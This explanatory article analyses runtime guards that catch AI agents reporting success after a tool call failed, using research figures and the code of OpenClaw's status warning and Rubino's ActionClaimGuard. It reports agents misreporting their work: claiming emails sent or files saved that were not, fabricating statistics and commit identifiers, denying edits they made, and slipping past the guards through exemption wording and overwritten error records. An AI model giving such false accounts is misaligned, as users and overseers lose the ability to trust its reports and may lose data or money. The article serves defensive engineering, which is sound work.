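# How runtime guards catch AI agents that report success after a tool call has failed

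## Tool calls, their status and the agent's reply

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model itself produces only text, so a program called the *runtime* carries out the actions it requests, such as saving a file, searching a database or sending an email. The runtime also returns the results to the model and delivers the finished reply to the user. Each action available to the model is a *tool*, and each use of a tool is a *tool call*.

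Most users see little besides the agent's reply. The model generates that reply like any other text, and nothing prevents it from writing "I've emailed Ana" when no email was sent. An agent can therefore report an action as done even though the tool call failed. Several developers and researchers have written guards against this, which are runtime checks that examine a run and intervene if the reply looks false. The guards differ mainly in what they examine.

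### One request through the loop

Take a user who types "save this note and email it to Ana".

1. The runtime sends the request to the model along with a list of tools, here `save_note` and `send_email`, each with a description and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model answers with a structured request to call `save_note` with the text of the note. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the company's instructions for developers who build on its Claude models, such a request consists of the tool's name, its input and an identifier.
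3. The runtime runs the actual program. The model never touches the disk or the mail server itself.
4. The runtime adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model either requests another call, here `send_email`, and the loop goes round once more, or it writes ordinary prose. That prose is the reply, and it ends the loop.

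The ordered record of the run, with its calls, arguments, results and messages, is the *trace*.

A failed tool call does not interrupt this process. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that the failure reaches the model only as more text in the conversation, and that the model's next output determines what happens: the same call again, a corrected call, a different tool, or a reply to the user. Models often do not retry. When the tool's message reported a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, without further guidance, five of the six open models tested, which had 7 to 35 billion parameters, repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. A fair number of failures that a second attempt might have fixed therefore remain, and the reply has to account for them.

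### The error flag

A runtime could try to guess from the wording of a result whether the call worked. Tool protocols spare it the guess with a separate field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and its July 2026 specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names the field `isError`. In that format the result of a failed email to Ana would look like this:

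```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Could not send to ana@example.com: mail server unavailable" }
  ],
  "isError": true
}
```

The model can use the text. Ordinary software can check the last line with a single comparison, without interpreting any English. The *tool status* is the success or error signal that the runtime records for a call, from this field or a similar one.

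The protocol has a separate channel for invalid requests, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. These protocol errors return a numbered error code and no result, so they have no `isError` field. A guard that checked only for `isError: true` would miss them. The specification recommends that clients pass execution errors to the model, but makes passing on protocol errors optional. Anthropic's equivalent field, `is_error`, is optional, and if a developer omits it, only the text of the result can show that the call failed.

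The flag also depends on a programmer writing the code that sets it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, uses the example of a small server that stores notes. The server's `delete-note` tool tries to remove a note, checks whether the removal worked and raises an exception if it did not. The protocol's software then turns the exception into a result with `isError: true`. Without that check, trying to delete a missing note would return the text "Deleted" and no error.

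### Which failures matter

A run can succeed even if its trace contains errors. Anthropic tells developers to expect Claude to make two or three corrected attempts after an invalid tool request before apologising to the user. Guards therefore need to identify which failures the user should hear about.

A *mutating call* is a call meant to change something, such as by writing a file or sending a message, rather than only read. *POLAR* (2026), a safety gate for tool-calling agents, makes a similar distinction between lookups and searches and writes, cancellations, payments and sends. A runtime also has to tell the two kinds of call apart, and the tools give it only partial help. MCP lets a tool's author attach a hint, `readOnlyHint`, to tools that change nothing. The default is false, so a tool without the hint counts as one that may change its environment. The Model Context Protocol (2026)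 project noted in a blog post that authors had been slow to adopt such hints, and its C# reference warns that the hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool accurately. A hint also applies to a whole tool, but some tools can both read and change things. For example, a command line can list a folder or delete it, depending on the arguments.

An *unresolved failure* is a failed mutating call whose intended effect no later call has achieved. If `send_email` fails and a second attempt succeeds, the failure is resolved and the reply need not mention it. Telling from a trace whether a failure was resolved takes some judgement, because the later call may have different arguments. If the first call misspelled Ana's address and the second corrected it, the second call still resolves the failure.

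A *success claim* is an explicit or implied statement in the agent's reply that it carried out an action. "I emailed the note to Ana" is explicit. "Ana has the note now" and, in context, "All set!" imply the same thing without naming the action.

An *unreported failure* occurs when a reply omits an unresolved failure or contradicts it by claiming success. For example, if a user asks for two things and the agent saves a note but fails at the other task, the reply "I saved the note" is true, but the user will probably think both were done.

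### Status, reply and world

The tool status, the agent's reply and what actually happened can each differ from the others. The table covers the email part of the request.

| Case | Status of `send_email` | Reply to the user | Ana's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of failure | Error | "I saved the note, but the email to Ana failed." | No email |
| Unreported failure | Error | "Done! I saved the note and emailed it to Ana." | No email |
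| Success reported by a tool that changed nothing | Success | "Done! I saved the note and emailed it to Ana." | No email: the mail program accepted the message and dropped it |
| Failure reported by a tool that did the work | Error, after a timeout | "I saved the note, but the email to Ana failed." | The email is there |
| Claim with no call behind it | None: the trace has no such call | "Done! I saved the note and emailed it to Ana." | No email |

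When an agent fails to send an email, the tool status is the same and the inbox stays empty whether the agent reports the failure or claims success. A *status guard* uses only the tool status, so if it fires on a false claim of success, it also fires on an honest report of failure. In program analysis, this is called an *over-approximation*.

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, labels the unreported failure "state false report" and includes a failed email among its examples. In another example, a tool uploads three of five files, and the agent reports that all five were uploaded. Neither value of a single true-or-false flag describes that partial success well.

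In the third and fourth cases, the reply agrees with the status, but the status is wrong. The fourth usually results from a timeout, as when the mail server sends the message but the confirmation arrives too late and the runtime records an error. Woo and colleagues caution that a timeout alone does not establish that the operation failed, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) treats this as an old lesson from distributed systems. Comparing the reply with the trace will not expose either case.

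In the last case, no tool ran, so there is no error to find. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, separates this case from a false claim of completion and defines it as an action the agent says it performed but which does not appear in the trace. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found agents that claimed to have sent a message, uploaded a file or completed a booking without making the relevant calls.

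### How often the reply departs from the status

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. They rigged the tool to return nothing usable, and counted a reply as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result could not support or declined with an invented excuse. Under a prompt typical of deployed systems, 0.0% of replies were dishonest when the result carried an error status, compared with 45.3% when it carried a success status and a blacked-out value.

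Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models a request together with the record of a tool call that had visibly failed. Human annotators found an unsupported claim of success in 22.8% of the replies written without special instructions. In the first three models tested, 85.0% of replies were false when the prompt forced a choice between given answers. Prompts that pushed the model to conceal the failure also produced many false replies, while neutral prompts produced almost none. Sethi and colleagues applied no such pressure, which probably accounts for most of the gap between the two studies. An error flag is usually enough to get an honest reply to an ordinary request, but not when the user presses the model for a particular answer.

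Better instructions also help. Sethi and colleagues audited the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found none that specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding one instruction, to declare retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues reduced the rate in their tests from 22.8% to 0.8% by requiring separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. They tested only failed calls, though, so their figures cannot show whether the same instructions make a model report completed work as not done.

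Both benchmarks deal mostly with information the agent could not obtain, and the email to Ana is a different kind of task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers a closer case, simulated customer-service conversations in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's closing message claimed success. These figures combine several rows of the table because Advani's labels compare the closing message with the final state of the database. The same count can include an agent that ignored an error, one that never made the call, and one that made the wrong change and believed it correct.

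### What a false "done" costs

A failed read often does no harm. An agent might look for a note under the wrong file name, get an error, list the folder and open the right file. The error stays in the trace but changes neither the answer nor the outside world. Failed reads do harm when the agent makes up the data it could not find, as with the invented balances that Sethi and colleagues recorded, but a user who doubts a balance can usually look it up again.

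When a mutating call fails, something is left undone, and the agent's reply is the user's best chance of finding out. The missing email to Ana is easy to fix if somebody knows about it, but nobody is looking for a problem after the agent says "Done!" Advani describes customer service cases in which orders stay open and refunds never arrive while the customer believes the matter is settled. A false "I backed up the folder" is worse, because the user may then delete the original. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) makes the general point that people or programs further down the line can recover from a failure only if it is reported clearly and honestly.

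The agent may also act on its own false claim. In one booking task in the data-leakage evaluation, the agent said it could see the reservation details while the browser still showed the payment page. It then created real calendar events for a reservation it had never seen confirmed.

Wrongly reporting a failure also causes problems. If the email went out and the agent reports a failure, the user or the agent sends it again, and Ana gets it twice. A duplicate payment would be more serious. *Cordon* (2026), a system that wraps agent actions in transactions, can roll back local changes such as a saved note but has to treat a message differently, because its release may be irreversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications as an irreversible action, along with financial transactions and deleting data.

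### What the runtime can do

Once a guard suspects an unreported failure, the runtime has four main options.

- It can append a warning: the user gets the model's reply as written, plus a line from the runtime stating that `send_email` failed.
- It can regenerate: the runtime withholds the reply and has the model write another, usually after a message that points out the failure.
- It can replace the reply with fixed text, such as "The email could not be sent", which no model wrote.
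- It can block delivery, so that the user receives no reply until a person or another program has dealt with the problem.

Guards make two kinds of mistake. In a *false alarm*, the runtime intervenes on an accurate reply, and in a *miss*, an unreported failure passes without intervention. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the runtime intervenes. A needless warning repeats what the reply already admitted, or confuses the reader. A needless regeneration takes another call to the model, and the new reply may be worse than the old. Replacing the reply with fixed text discards whatever was true and useful in it, including the news that the note is safe, and blocking the reply leaves the user with nothing. To regenerate or replace a reply, the runtime must also hold it back until the guard has finished, so it can't show the reply word by word as the model writes.

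A critic model's accuracy on recorded runs does not show whether its interventions will help. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) tested a critic that separated good runs from bad ones very well offline. When its verdicts triggered interventions in live runs, one agent model's performance fell by 26 percentage points and another's barely changed.

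## OpenClaw: a warning triggered by tool status

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, built by Peter Steinberger, that people talk to through ordinary messaging apps. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, called it the hottest project in AI at the end of January, when it was two months old and had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and those names still appear in some of its older code.

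In early 2026, OpenClaw merged a change (#16131) that made the runtime add its own warning after a mutating tool call failed. The rule relies almost entirely on tool status rather than the wording of the reply, so it is a good example of a status guard.

### When any reply hid the error

In OpenClaw, `payloads.ts` assembles the messages sent to the user at the end of a run. Before #16131, it included a notice about a failed tool call only if the model had written no reply and the error did not look recoverable. An error counted as recoverable if its text contained "required", "missing", "invalid" or one of a few similar words. These words probably meant that the model had supplied bad arguments, and since the model had already received the error, the programmers expected it to try again without bothering the user.

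The error notice was meant to ensure that users got a message when a tool failed and the model wrote nothing. Clawdbot's *fix: show tool error fallback for tool-only replies* dealt with runs that ended on a tool call with no closing text. In its test, a shell command exits with an error code and the model writes nothing, so the user gets the error notice.

That rule could not expose a false success claim in a closing message. The claim was itself a reply, so it hid the error notice from the users who most needed to see it.

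In *fix: preserve bootstrap paths and expose failed mutations*, Swader and gumadeiras reversed the rule for mutating calls. In one of their tests, the agent replies "Done." after a call to the `write` tool fails with the error "file missing". Under the old rule, either the reply or the word "missing" in the error would have been enough to hide this failure. Under the new rule, the user receives "Done." and then a second message that the write failed. According to a comment in the code, the aim is not to "silently confirm actions that did not happen". The old rule still applies to failed reads, which produce a notice only when there is no reply and the error looks unrecoverable.

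### Sorting calls by name and arguments

The new rule depends on distinguishing mutating calls from reads. OpenClaw does this by checking the tool's name against a hand-written list and, for some tools, by also checking the arguments.

| Tool | When OpenClaw treats a call as mutating |
|---|---|
| `write`, `edit`, `apply_patch` | Always |
| `exec`, `bash` (shell commands) | Always |
| `sessions_send` (messages to another agent session) | Always |
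| `message` | If the action is one such as send, reply, edit or delete, or if the call contains message text |
| `process` (running programs) | If the action is to write, send keys, submit, paste or kill |
| `session_status` | If the call names a model to switch to |
| `cron`, `gateway`, `canvas`, and names ending in `_actions` | Unless the action is on a list of read-only verbs, such as get, list or search |
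| `nodes` | Unless the action is list |
| Other names that start with `message_` or contain "send" | Always |
| Everything else | Never |

A single label per tool can't distinguish calls that change something from calls that only read, so OpenClaw also looks at the arguments of some calls. A call to `session_status` normally just reports on a conversation, but it can also change which model the conversation uses, and OpenClaw treats it as mutating only in that case. OpenClaw doesn't make this distinction for shell commands, so listing a folder with `exec` counts as a mutation, just as deleting it does.

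The last row matters for anyone who adds tools. In the request to save a note and email it to Ana, the `send_email` tool would count as mutating because its name contains "send". The `save_note` tool matches nothing on the list, so if it failed and the agent wrote "I saved the note", no warning would follow. OpenClaw's `browser` tool also matches nothing, even when the agent uses it to submit a form. A tool called `get_sender_name` would count as mutating because "sender" begins with "send". The Model Context Protocol's default for unlabelled tools is more cautious.

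### The fingerprint and the stored error

To tell whether a later call has resolved a failure, the runtime has to recognise the same action when it comes round again. When a mutating call starts, OpenClaw builds an *action fingerprint*, a line of text meant to identify the action. The fingerprint combines the tool's name, the kind of action and whichever of eleven listed arguments the call contains, such as a file path, a recipient or a message identifier. At the end comes a short description of the call that the runtime generates itself. For one of the test cases, the result is:

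```text
tool=write|path=/tmp/demo.txt|id=42|meta=write /tmp/demo.txt
```

The eleven arguments don't include the text to be written to the file, so a second attempt with different text still counts as the same action.

The runtime remembers failures in a single variable, `lastToolError`. Each time a tool call ends, it updates the variable as follows (a paraphrase of the code):

```text
if this call failed:
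    stored error = this call
otherwise, if the stored error is a mutating call:
    if this call has the same fingerprint:
        stored error = nothing
otherwise:
    stored error = nothing
```

Swader and gumadeiras tested this with a simulated full disk. The `write` tool fails on `/tmp/demo.txt`, and the runtime stores the error. In one test, the agent then reads the same file successfully, but the error stays because reads have no fingerprint. If only one of two calls has a fingerprint, the runtime treats them as different actions and keeps the error. In another test, the agent writes to the same path again and succeeds, and the runtime clears the error. In a third, the agent fails on `/tmp/a.txt` and then succeeds on `/tmp/b.txt`, and the error stays because the paths differ.

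This clearing rule spares users many unnecessary warnings. In July, Willison (2026) relayed a report that newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8, sometimes add invented fields when they call the edit tool in Pi, the agent toolkit whose libraries OpenClaw uses. The edit itself is usually correct, but Pi rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. If the next attempt edits the same file successfully, the two calls' fingerprints match, and the user need not be told about the rejected call.

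### Why an honest reply does not stop the warning

If the variable still holds a failed mutating tool call when the run ends, the runtime sends the model's reply unchanged and appends a message with a warning sign, the tool's name and the word "failed". In the #16131 version, the error text followed.

OpenClaw compares the warning with the reply only to avoid sending the same notice twice. It normalises the text of both and drops the warning if any message in the reply is identical to it. In the corresponding test, the agent's reply is the runtime's own warning, word for word.

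A real agent is unlikely to use that wording. It might write "I couldn't save the file because the disk is full," which is accurate and clearer than the warning, but the user would get both because the texts differ. The code requires the whole message to match, so even an agent that copied the warning exactly and added "Shall I try another folder?" would fail the comparison.

The April version of the function in OpenClaw (2026) makes the same comparison. It also checks whether a reply exists, but this matters only for calls it does not class as mutating. The function does not check for a success claim or an admission of failure.

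### How many warnings tell the user something new

The earlier discussion called a status guard an over-approximation, and OpenClaw's rule makes it possible to work out what that means in practice. Take an idealised version of the guard first, one that remembers every unresolved failure and forgets only those that the agent has since put right. Let *F* be the set of unresolved failures and *U* the unreported ones among them. The guard fires on everything in *F*. Because *U* lies wholly inside *F*, the guard has no misses, and its false alarms are the failures that the agent reported honestly. The share of warnings that tell the user something new is

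$$\frac{|U|}{|F|}$$

Suppose, for example, that an agent has 60 unresolved failures in a month, one per reply, and honestly reports 45 of them. The guard sends 60 warnings. Fifteen of these (25%) correct a false or incomplete reply, and the other 45 repeat what the user has just read.

If a better model reports 57 of the 60 failures, the guard still sends 60 warnings, but only three, or 5%, are useful. The useful share falls as false success claims become rarer. If OpenClaw's agents made such claims at the rates that Zhu and colleagues measured, about 23 in every 100 warnings would be useful without special instructions, and fewer than one in 100 with the stricter reply format. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks from OpenClaw's, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change.

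The guard can still be useful even if few of its warnings are informative. Appending a line is the mildest intervention available to a runtime, and 57 redundant lines may be acceptable if users learn about three emails that were never sent. But people who keep getting redundant warnings may stop reading them and miss the three useful ones.

Refining the status check cannot raise the share by separating honest replies from false ones, because both follow the same recorded error. To tell them apart, a guard must read the reply, as Rubino's does.

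### Warnings about work that was done

The calculation assumed that the guard clears a failure once the agent has fixed it. OpenClaw's guard clears it only if the fingerprints match, and agents often fix failures in other ways.

Suppose `write` fails on a file and the agent creates the file with a shell command instead. The file now exists with the right contents, but the runtime still sends its warning. The fingerprint of the first call starts with `tool=write` and that of the second with `tool=exec`, so they cannot match. The same happens when `edit` fails and the agent rewrites the whole file with `write`. A changed argument also prevents a match. If the agent misspells Ana's address in one call and corrects it in the next, the recipient in the fingerprint differs, and the runtime sends the warning even though Ana has her email.

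If the invented month also included 20 such repaired failures, all with accurate replies, the guard would send 80 warnings in total, of which 15 (about 19%) would be useful.

I think the lower percentage matters less than how these extra warnings look to the user. If the agent has already reported the failure, the warning is redundant but consistent with its reply.

If the agent replies "I saved the file" after it repairs a failed write, the runtime still adds a warning that the write failed. The user then has to open the folder to find out which is true.

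The same contradiction arises when the tool status itself is wrong. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Coding Tool Bug* describes a bug report, #45770, that OpenClaw's edit tool sometimes returned "failed" after changing the file as intended. A single user filed the report, for version 2026.3.12 on macOS, and the project had not confirmed it when the article appeared. If the report is right, an agent that checked the file and truthfully wrote "I've made the change" would still have triggered a warning. The clearing rule would remove the warning only if a later edit to the same file returned a success, so the remedy is to check the file itself.

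### Failures that pass without a warning

An over-approximation flags every case it is meant to catch. The idealised guard does that, but OpenClaw's does not, because `lastToolError` holds only one failure at a time. Under the rule in #16131, any new failure replaces the old one:

| Event | Stored error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Writing `a.txt` fails | `a.txt` |
| Writing `b.txt` fails | `b.txt` |
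| Writing `b.txt` again succeeds | None |
| The agent replies "I saved both files." | None, so no warning |

The retry clears the error for `b.txt`, as it should. The error for `a.txt` had already gone.

A failed read can cause the same problem in fewer steps. If writing `a.txt` fails and the agent then fails to read another file, the read error replaces the stored write error. The agent's reply suppresses warnings about read errors, so the user sees "I saved the file" with no warning. This could easily happen, since an agent whose write has just failed may well read other files to find the cause.

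In April the function that builds the reply still accepted only one `lastToolError`, so a reply that concealed two failures could get a warning about only one, even if no call overwrote an earlier error. The guard could close this gap without reading the reply if it kept a list of failures and removed each one when a call with the same fingerprint succeeded.

A fingerprint that is too coarse also causes missed warnings. Suppose the agent has to correct a date and add a paragraph in the same file. The first edit fails and the second succeeds. Both calls have the same tool name and path, so unless the runtime's short description tells them apart, the second edit's success clears the first edit's failure. The date is still wrong and no warning appears. Ignoring the content is mostly harmless for `write`, which replaces a whole file. It is riskier for edits and messages, since two different emails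 to Ana can share a fingerprint.

Other failures are never recorded in the variable. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes a case in GitLab's own agent software. A tool that was supposed to create a merge request (a proposal to add code to a project) returned an HTTP 403 error, meaning the server had refused the request. The software detected failures by searching the returned text for certain phrases. This error contained none of them, so the software recorded a success and went on to the next step without a merge request. OpenClaw's runtime checks both the error flag and the result before it counts a call as successful, but checking the result finds only the forms of error that the programmers anticipated.

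The guard has no status to check when the runtime makes no tool call. ClawKit, a third-party troubleshooting site for OpenClaw, describes a fault in which some models wrote tool requests as plain text or in another format, and the runtime failed to convert them into structured calls. The tool never ran, but the agent claimed to have used it.

### Exceptions for runs and tools

After #16131, the project kept adjusting when the warning appears. A change to its Telegram support, #17883, suppressed the warning when the agent had produced an answer after its tool calls. This stopped warnings about failed reads that the agent had worked around. Failed mutating calls still produced a warning, because the code handled them before checking whether an answer existed.

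OpenClaw's *Heartbeat: allow suppressing tool warnings*, merged as #18497, went further by adding a setting, off by default, that silences all tool warnings during heartbeats, including those for mutating calls. A heartbeat is a run that OpenClaw starts on a timer, every 30 minutes by default, so that the agent can look for things to do without a message from the user. At that rate, one persistent fault could produce up to 48 warnings a day. But there may be nobody watching a heartbeat run, so a user who turns the setting on loses the warnings when they might be most needed.

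Some users wanted the same for ordinary conversations. SynapseAI's *Feature Request*, a copy of issue #20284, describes a user who had turned on `messages.suppressToolErrors` and found that it hid errors from failed reads but not from failed writes, shell commands or messages between sessions. The user had told the agent to respond gracefully when `sessions_send` failed, but the runtime still put its own error message into the chat. This user ran into the false alarm derived above, and the extra message was more disruptive when the agent handled the failure well.

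The project also shortened the message. OpenClaw's *docs: document verbose-gated tool error details* records that the warning now leaves out the raw error text unless the user turns on the "verbose" setting, which is meant for debugging. The raw text could contain fragments of file paths and messages from the model's provider, which do not belong in a group chat. But without it, a user who gets a contradictory warning has less information, because they can't tell from "Write failed" whether the disk was full or the first attempt just had a typo.

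By mid-April, these exceptions had grown into an ordered set of rules. The first row that fits the stored error decides:

| Stored error | Warning? |
|---|---|
| Any failure, in a run with warnings turned off | No |
| A shell command, with verbose off | No, unless the command timed out in a scheduled job |
| `sessions_send` | No |
| Any other mutating call | Yes |
| Any other call, with `messages.suppressToolErrors` on | No |
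| Any other call | Only if there is no reply and the error does not look recoverable |

OpenClaw thus met part of the request in #20284. The general setting still did not silence warnings about a failed `write`, but `sessions_send` and shell commands had their own exceptions. According to a comment in the code, `sessions_send` had one because the other session may have received the message despite a timeout or an error. The status was therefore not reliable enough to justify a warning.

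The exception for shell commands is the larger one. It prevents many false alarms, since `exec` counts as mutating whatever the command does, and many commands return an error code for harmless reasons, such as a search that finds no match. But agents also use the shell to create files, install programs and send data, and in normal use the function no longer reports those failures. It also no longer produces a message when a failed command is followed by no reply, the case that the Clawdbot fix had addressed.

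In the March bug report *Agent fabricates successful execution output after tool failure*, enchantress1016 describes asking an OpenClaw agent for a Python script to compute statistics from a data file. The agent was running in NemoClaw, a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Its shell command failed because the sandbox had no program called `python`. The agent still presented made-up statistics and row counts, and said the script was ready and saved in the workspace. The report mentions no warning and does not establish the cause. Under the April rules, with verbose off, a failed `exec` followed by that reply would produce no warning.

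The exceptions may also hide a serious failure because the runtime keeps the error in a single variable. They apply when the runtime builds the reply, after it has chosen which error to store. If the runtime still stored errors in April as it had under #16131, a failed `write` followed by a harmless failed search in the shell would leave the search as the stored error. The exceptions would then suppress the warning about the search, and the reply would include no warning about the failed write.

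Later OpenClaw releases also cut back on failure warnings. One change stopped the web interface from showing a prominent red error banner for an internal tool failure when the agent went on to give a normal final answer. Another fix, in the release notes that list #94072, removed a misleading failure warning that had followed successful Discord replies. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, from September, contains 1,245 merged changes, so the April rules may well have changed too.

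Exempting a tool from the warnings can make the guard miss more unreported failures without raising the share of warnings that are useful. In the invented month, the agent honestly reported 45 of its 60 unresolved failures. Suppose that 40 of the 60 were shell commands and that the agent reported those at the same rate, so 30 were reported and 10 were not. Exempting shell commands removes 30 false alarms but creates 10 misses. The guard now sends 20 warnings, of which five are useful. The share is still 25%, but the guard catches five unreported failures instead of 15. An exemption improves the share only if the agent reports failures of that tool more honestly than others, or if those failures tend not to matter. That is plausible for shell searches, but not for a shell command that was supposed to save the user's file.

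## Rubino: matching the reply's words against the record of calls

Rubino is a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine and is accessible through a terminal or an HTTP API. Jhon Rojas wrote it in Ruby. According to its README, it comes with 27 tools, including `read`, `write`, `edit`, `git` and `shell`, and every shell command needs approval.

Rubino's runtime has a guard called `ActionClaimGuard`, which searches the reply for wording that usually reports an action and checks any match against a count of the tool calls that ran. According to Rubino's *Class* page on the guard, its main target is a model that writes "Saved the file" without having called any tool. OpenClaw's warning can't catch that case, because there is no failed call to trigger it.

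The rules below are from version 0.5.0 (June 2026). *rubino agent* (Rojas, 2026) lists three later releases, the last from July 1, and any of them may have changed the guard.

### Four rules

If the model claims to have changed directory, the runtime replaces the reply with a fixed text explaining how the user can give the agent access to another folder. The claim can't be true, because Rubino has no tool for changing directory and each shell command starts from the same folder. The developers saw no point in asking the model to try again, since that would only encourage it to repeat the claim.

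If the model claims to have taken some other action, such as editing a file or running the tests, but made no call, the runtime sends it a corrective message and has it answer again. After two corrections, the runtime replaces the reply with a fixed text.

A third rule covers calls that never ran because they were refused or blocked. The user may have refused permission, or Rubino may have been running a single command with nobody there to approve the call, in which case the runtime blocks it. If the model then reports success, a fixed text replaces the reply. The same happens if the reply contains a diff, a line-by-line list of changes that a programmer can apply to files with `git apply`. Models whose writes the runtime had blocked sometimes produced diffs for files they had never read, and applying these would have corrupted the files. The guard checks for a diff before it checks for an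 admission, so it also replaces a reply such as "the write was blocked, but here is the patch".

The last rule deals with the opposite error, a false report that the agent did no work. When a run reaches its limit, by default 25 rounds of tool calls, the runtime prompts the model to summarize its work without making more tool calls. Some of these summaries included the claim that the agent hadn't read or edited any files when it had done both. A programmer who believed this could overlook correct changes. The runtime now writes a note with the true number of calls and edits to the error output or an event log, to keep it out of the text that other programs capture. A script that saves only the reply therefore keeps the false summary without the correction.

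For the first three rules, the order of the checks matters (a paraphrase of the code):

```text
if any tool ran in this run:               deliver the reply
if a call was denied or blocked:
    if the reply claims success or has a diff:  replace it
    otherwise:                             deliver it
if the reply ends with a question:         deliver it
if the user asked for no action:           deliver it
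if it claims a change of directory:        replace it
if it admits being unable to act:          deliver it
if it claims any other action:
    if two corrections have gone out:      replace it
    otherwise:                             send a correction
otherwise:                                 deliver it
```

### How the guard finds a claim

The guard starts from a list of verbs, each linked to the tools that could carry out the action. "Saved" is linked to `write`, `edit` and two similar tools, "installed" to `shell`, and "committed" to `git` and `shell`. It challenges a claim only if at least one of the linked tools was available to the model.

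The patterns require both a verb and wording that marks the action as the agent's own, so advice such as "you can run the tests" doesn't match. The verb can come just after a first-person phrase, as in "I saved" or "let me add", open a sentence or list item, as in "Saved the file", or come soon after "Done" or a tick mark. Promises such as "I'll update the file" also count, because a reply without a tool call ends the run and the promised update won't happen.

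The developers added two more sets of patterns after the verb patterns missed some false claims. One covers statements about the state of a file, such as "the file now contains". It requires the word "now", so it ignores plain descriptions such as "the file contains a bug". The other covers Git, a program for tracking versions of code. The developers added it after a reply announced a new branch "committed as" an identifier that the model had made up. The earlier patterns missed this claim because the verb was in mid-sentence with no "I" before it.

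Suppose a user asks Rubino to save a note, the model calls no tool, and the run ends with one of four replies.

- "Done! I saved the note and emailed it to Ana." The Git patterns find nothing. The pattern for changed files finds "I" directly before "saved", `write` is available, and the runtime sends a correction. The email plays no part in this, because neither "emailed" nor "sent" is on the list. "I emailed the note to Ana", on its own, would reach the user.
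- "notes.md now contains your shopping list." None of the listed verbs appears, but "now contains" matches, and the runtime sends a correction.
- "You can save the note as notes.md." The word "save" is on the list, but "you can" doesn't mark the agent's own action. The reply passes, as it should.
- "Your note is in notes.md." There is no listed verb, no "now" and nothing about Git. The reply passes, although it is just as false as the first.

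A bare "Done." also passes, because the patterns match "Done" only when a verb follows it. OpenClaw's test of its warning used "Done." as the false reply.

The guard links verbs to tools, so it ignores "I saved the file" if the user has turned off every tool that can write a file. A correction would ask for a call that the model can't make. But without those tools, the model is even less likely to have saved anything. The directory rule handles the same situation by replacing the reply at once, and the runtime could do that here too.

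### Exemptions, and what slips through them

The guard exempts any reply that ends with a question. Without this exemption, "Which file should I save it in?" would count as a claim, because "I" comes right before "save". But the exemption also lets through "I saved the note. Shall I email it to Ana?" Chat models often end with an offer like that, so this is probably the widest of the three gaps.

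The guard also checks what the user asked for. If the request was "Outline the plan, but don't implement it yet", a reply that begins "First I'll add a cache" is what the user wanted. Before the guard exempted such requests, its corrections made the model apologise for following instructions. The guard recognises these requests by their wording, such as "don't" followed within 30 characters by a verb like "run" or "change". So "Save the note, but don't change anything else" also switches the claim check off for that run, even though it asks for an action. "Save this list of steps" does the same, because "list" followed by "steps" looks like a request for a plan.

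The third exemption is for replies that admit the agent couldn't act. "I can't save it yet, but I'll write the file once you give me access" is honest, though "I'll write" matches a pattern. The guard exempts any reply that contains a phrase such as "can't", "unable to" or "there is no". This broad matching can't cause false alarms because it only exempts replies, and a comment in the code calls it safe for that reason. But it can let false claims through. For example, "I saved the note. You don't have to do anything else" passes even if the save failed, because "don't have" is on the list.

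### Two corrections, then a fixed reply

The program that runs the conversation acts on the guard's result. Its source, on Rubino's *Class* page for the agent loop, shows how regeneration works. The steps for a false "Saved the note" are below.

1. The runtime adds a corrective message to the conversation, in the position of a message from the user. It names the claimed action and points out that there was no tool call, so the file is unchanged. The model must either make the call or admit plainly that it did not act, and explain why.
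2. The model answers again. If it calls `write`, the run carries on as usual. If it claims success a second time without a call, the runtime sends a shorter message that leaves out the accusation. This one asks for "ONE actual tool call" or a single line explaining why the model can't make it.
3. If the model still claims success, the runtime discards the reply and delivers a fixed text. The text states that nothing changed on disk and offers to do the work if the user tells the agent to proceed.

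If the model doesn't correct its reply, it can therefore write three versions before the user gets a reply that the model didn't write. Each round counts towards the run's limit. The comments credit the general method to Aider, another coding agent.

The user may see the false text before the fixed text replaces it. If a run might have to pause for approval, Rubino waits for the model's complete response. In other runs it can show the text as the model writes it, so "Saved the note" may already be on the screen when the guard checks it. To retract such claims, the fixed text adds that any "previous lines" claiming otherwise are not a real result.

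The limit used to be three corrections, each with the full accusation. According to the developers, this sent the model into a "confession spiral" in which it stopped acting, apologised before anyone had complained and made up accounts of its earlier actions. A legitimate change of instructions from the user was also held up for three turns. A short new instruction got the model working again, and the developers concluded that the repeated accusations had made things worse. They lowered the limit to two and softened the second message.

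This account is plausible, but it rests on one bug report, with no count of affected runs. The developers also changed the number of corrections and their wording at the same time, so the report can't show which change helped. A likely mechanism is that the corrections stay in the conversation, so by the third, the model is continuing a transcript in which it has repeatedly been corrected for false claims, and another admission fits that transcript better than a tool call does.

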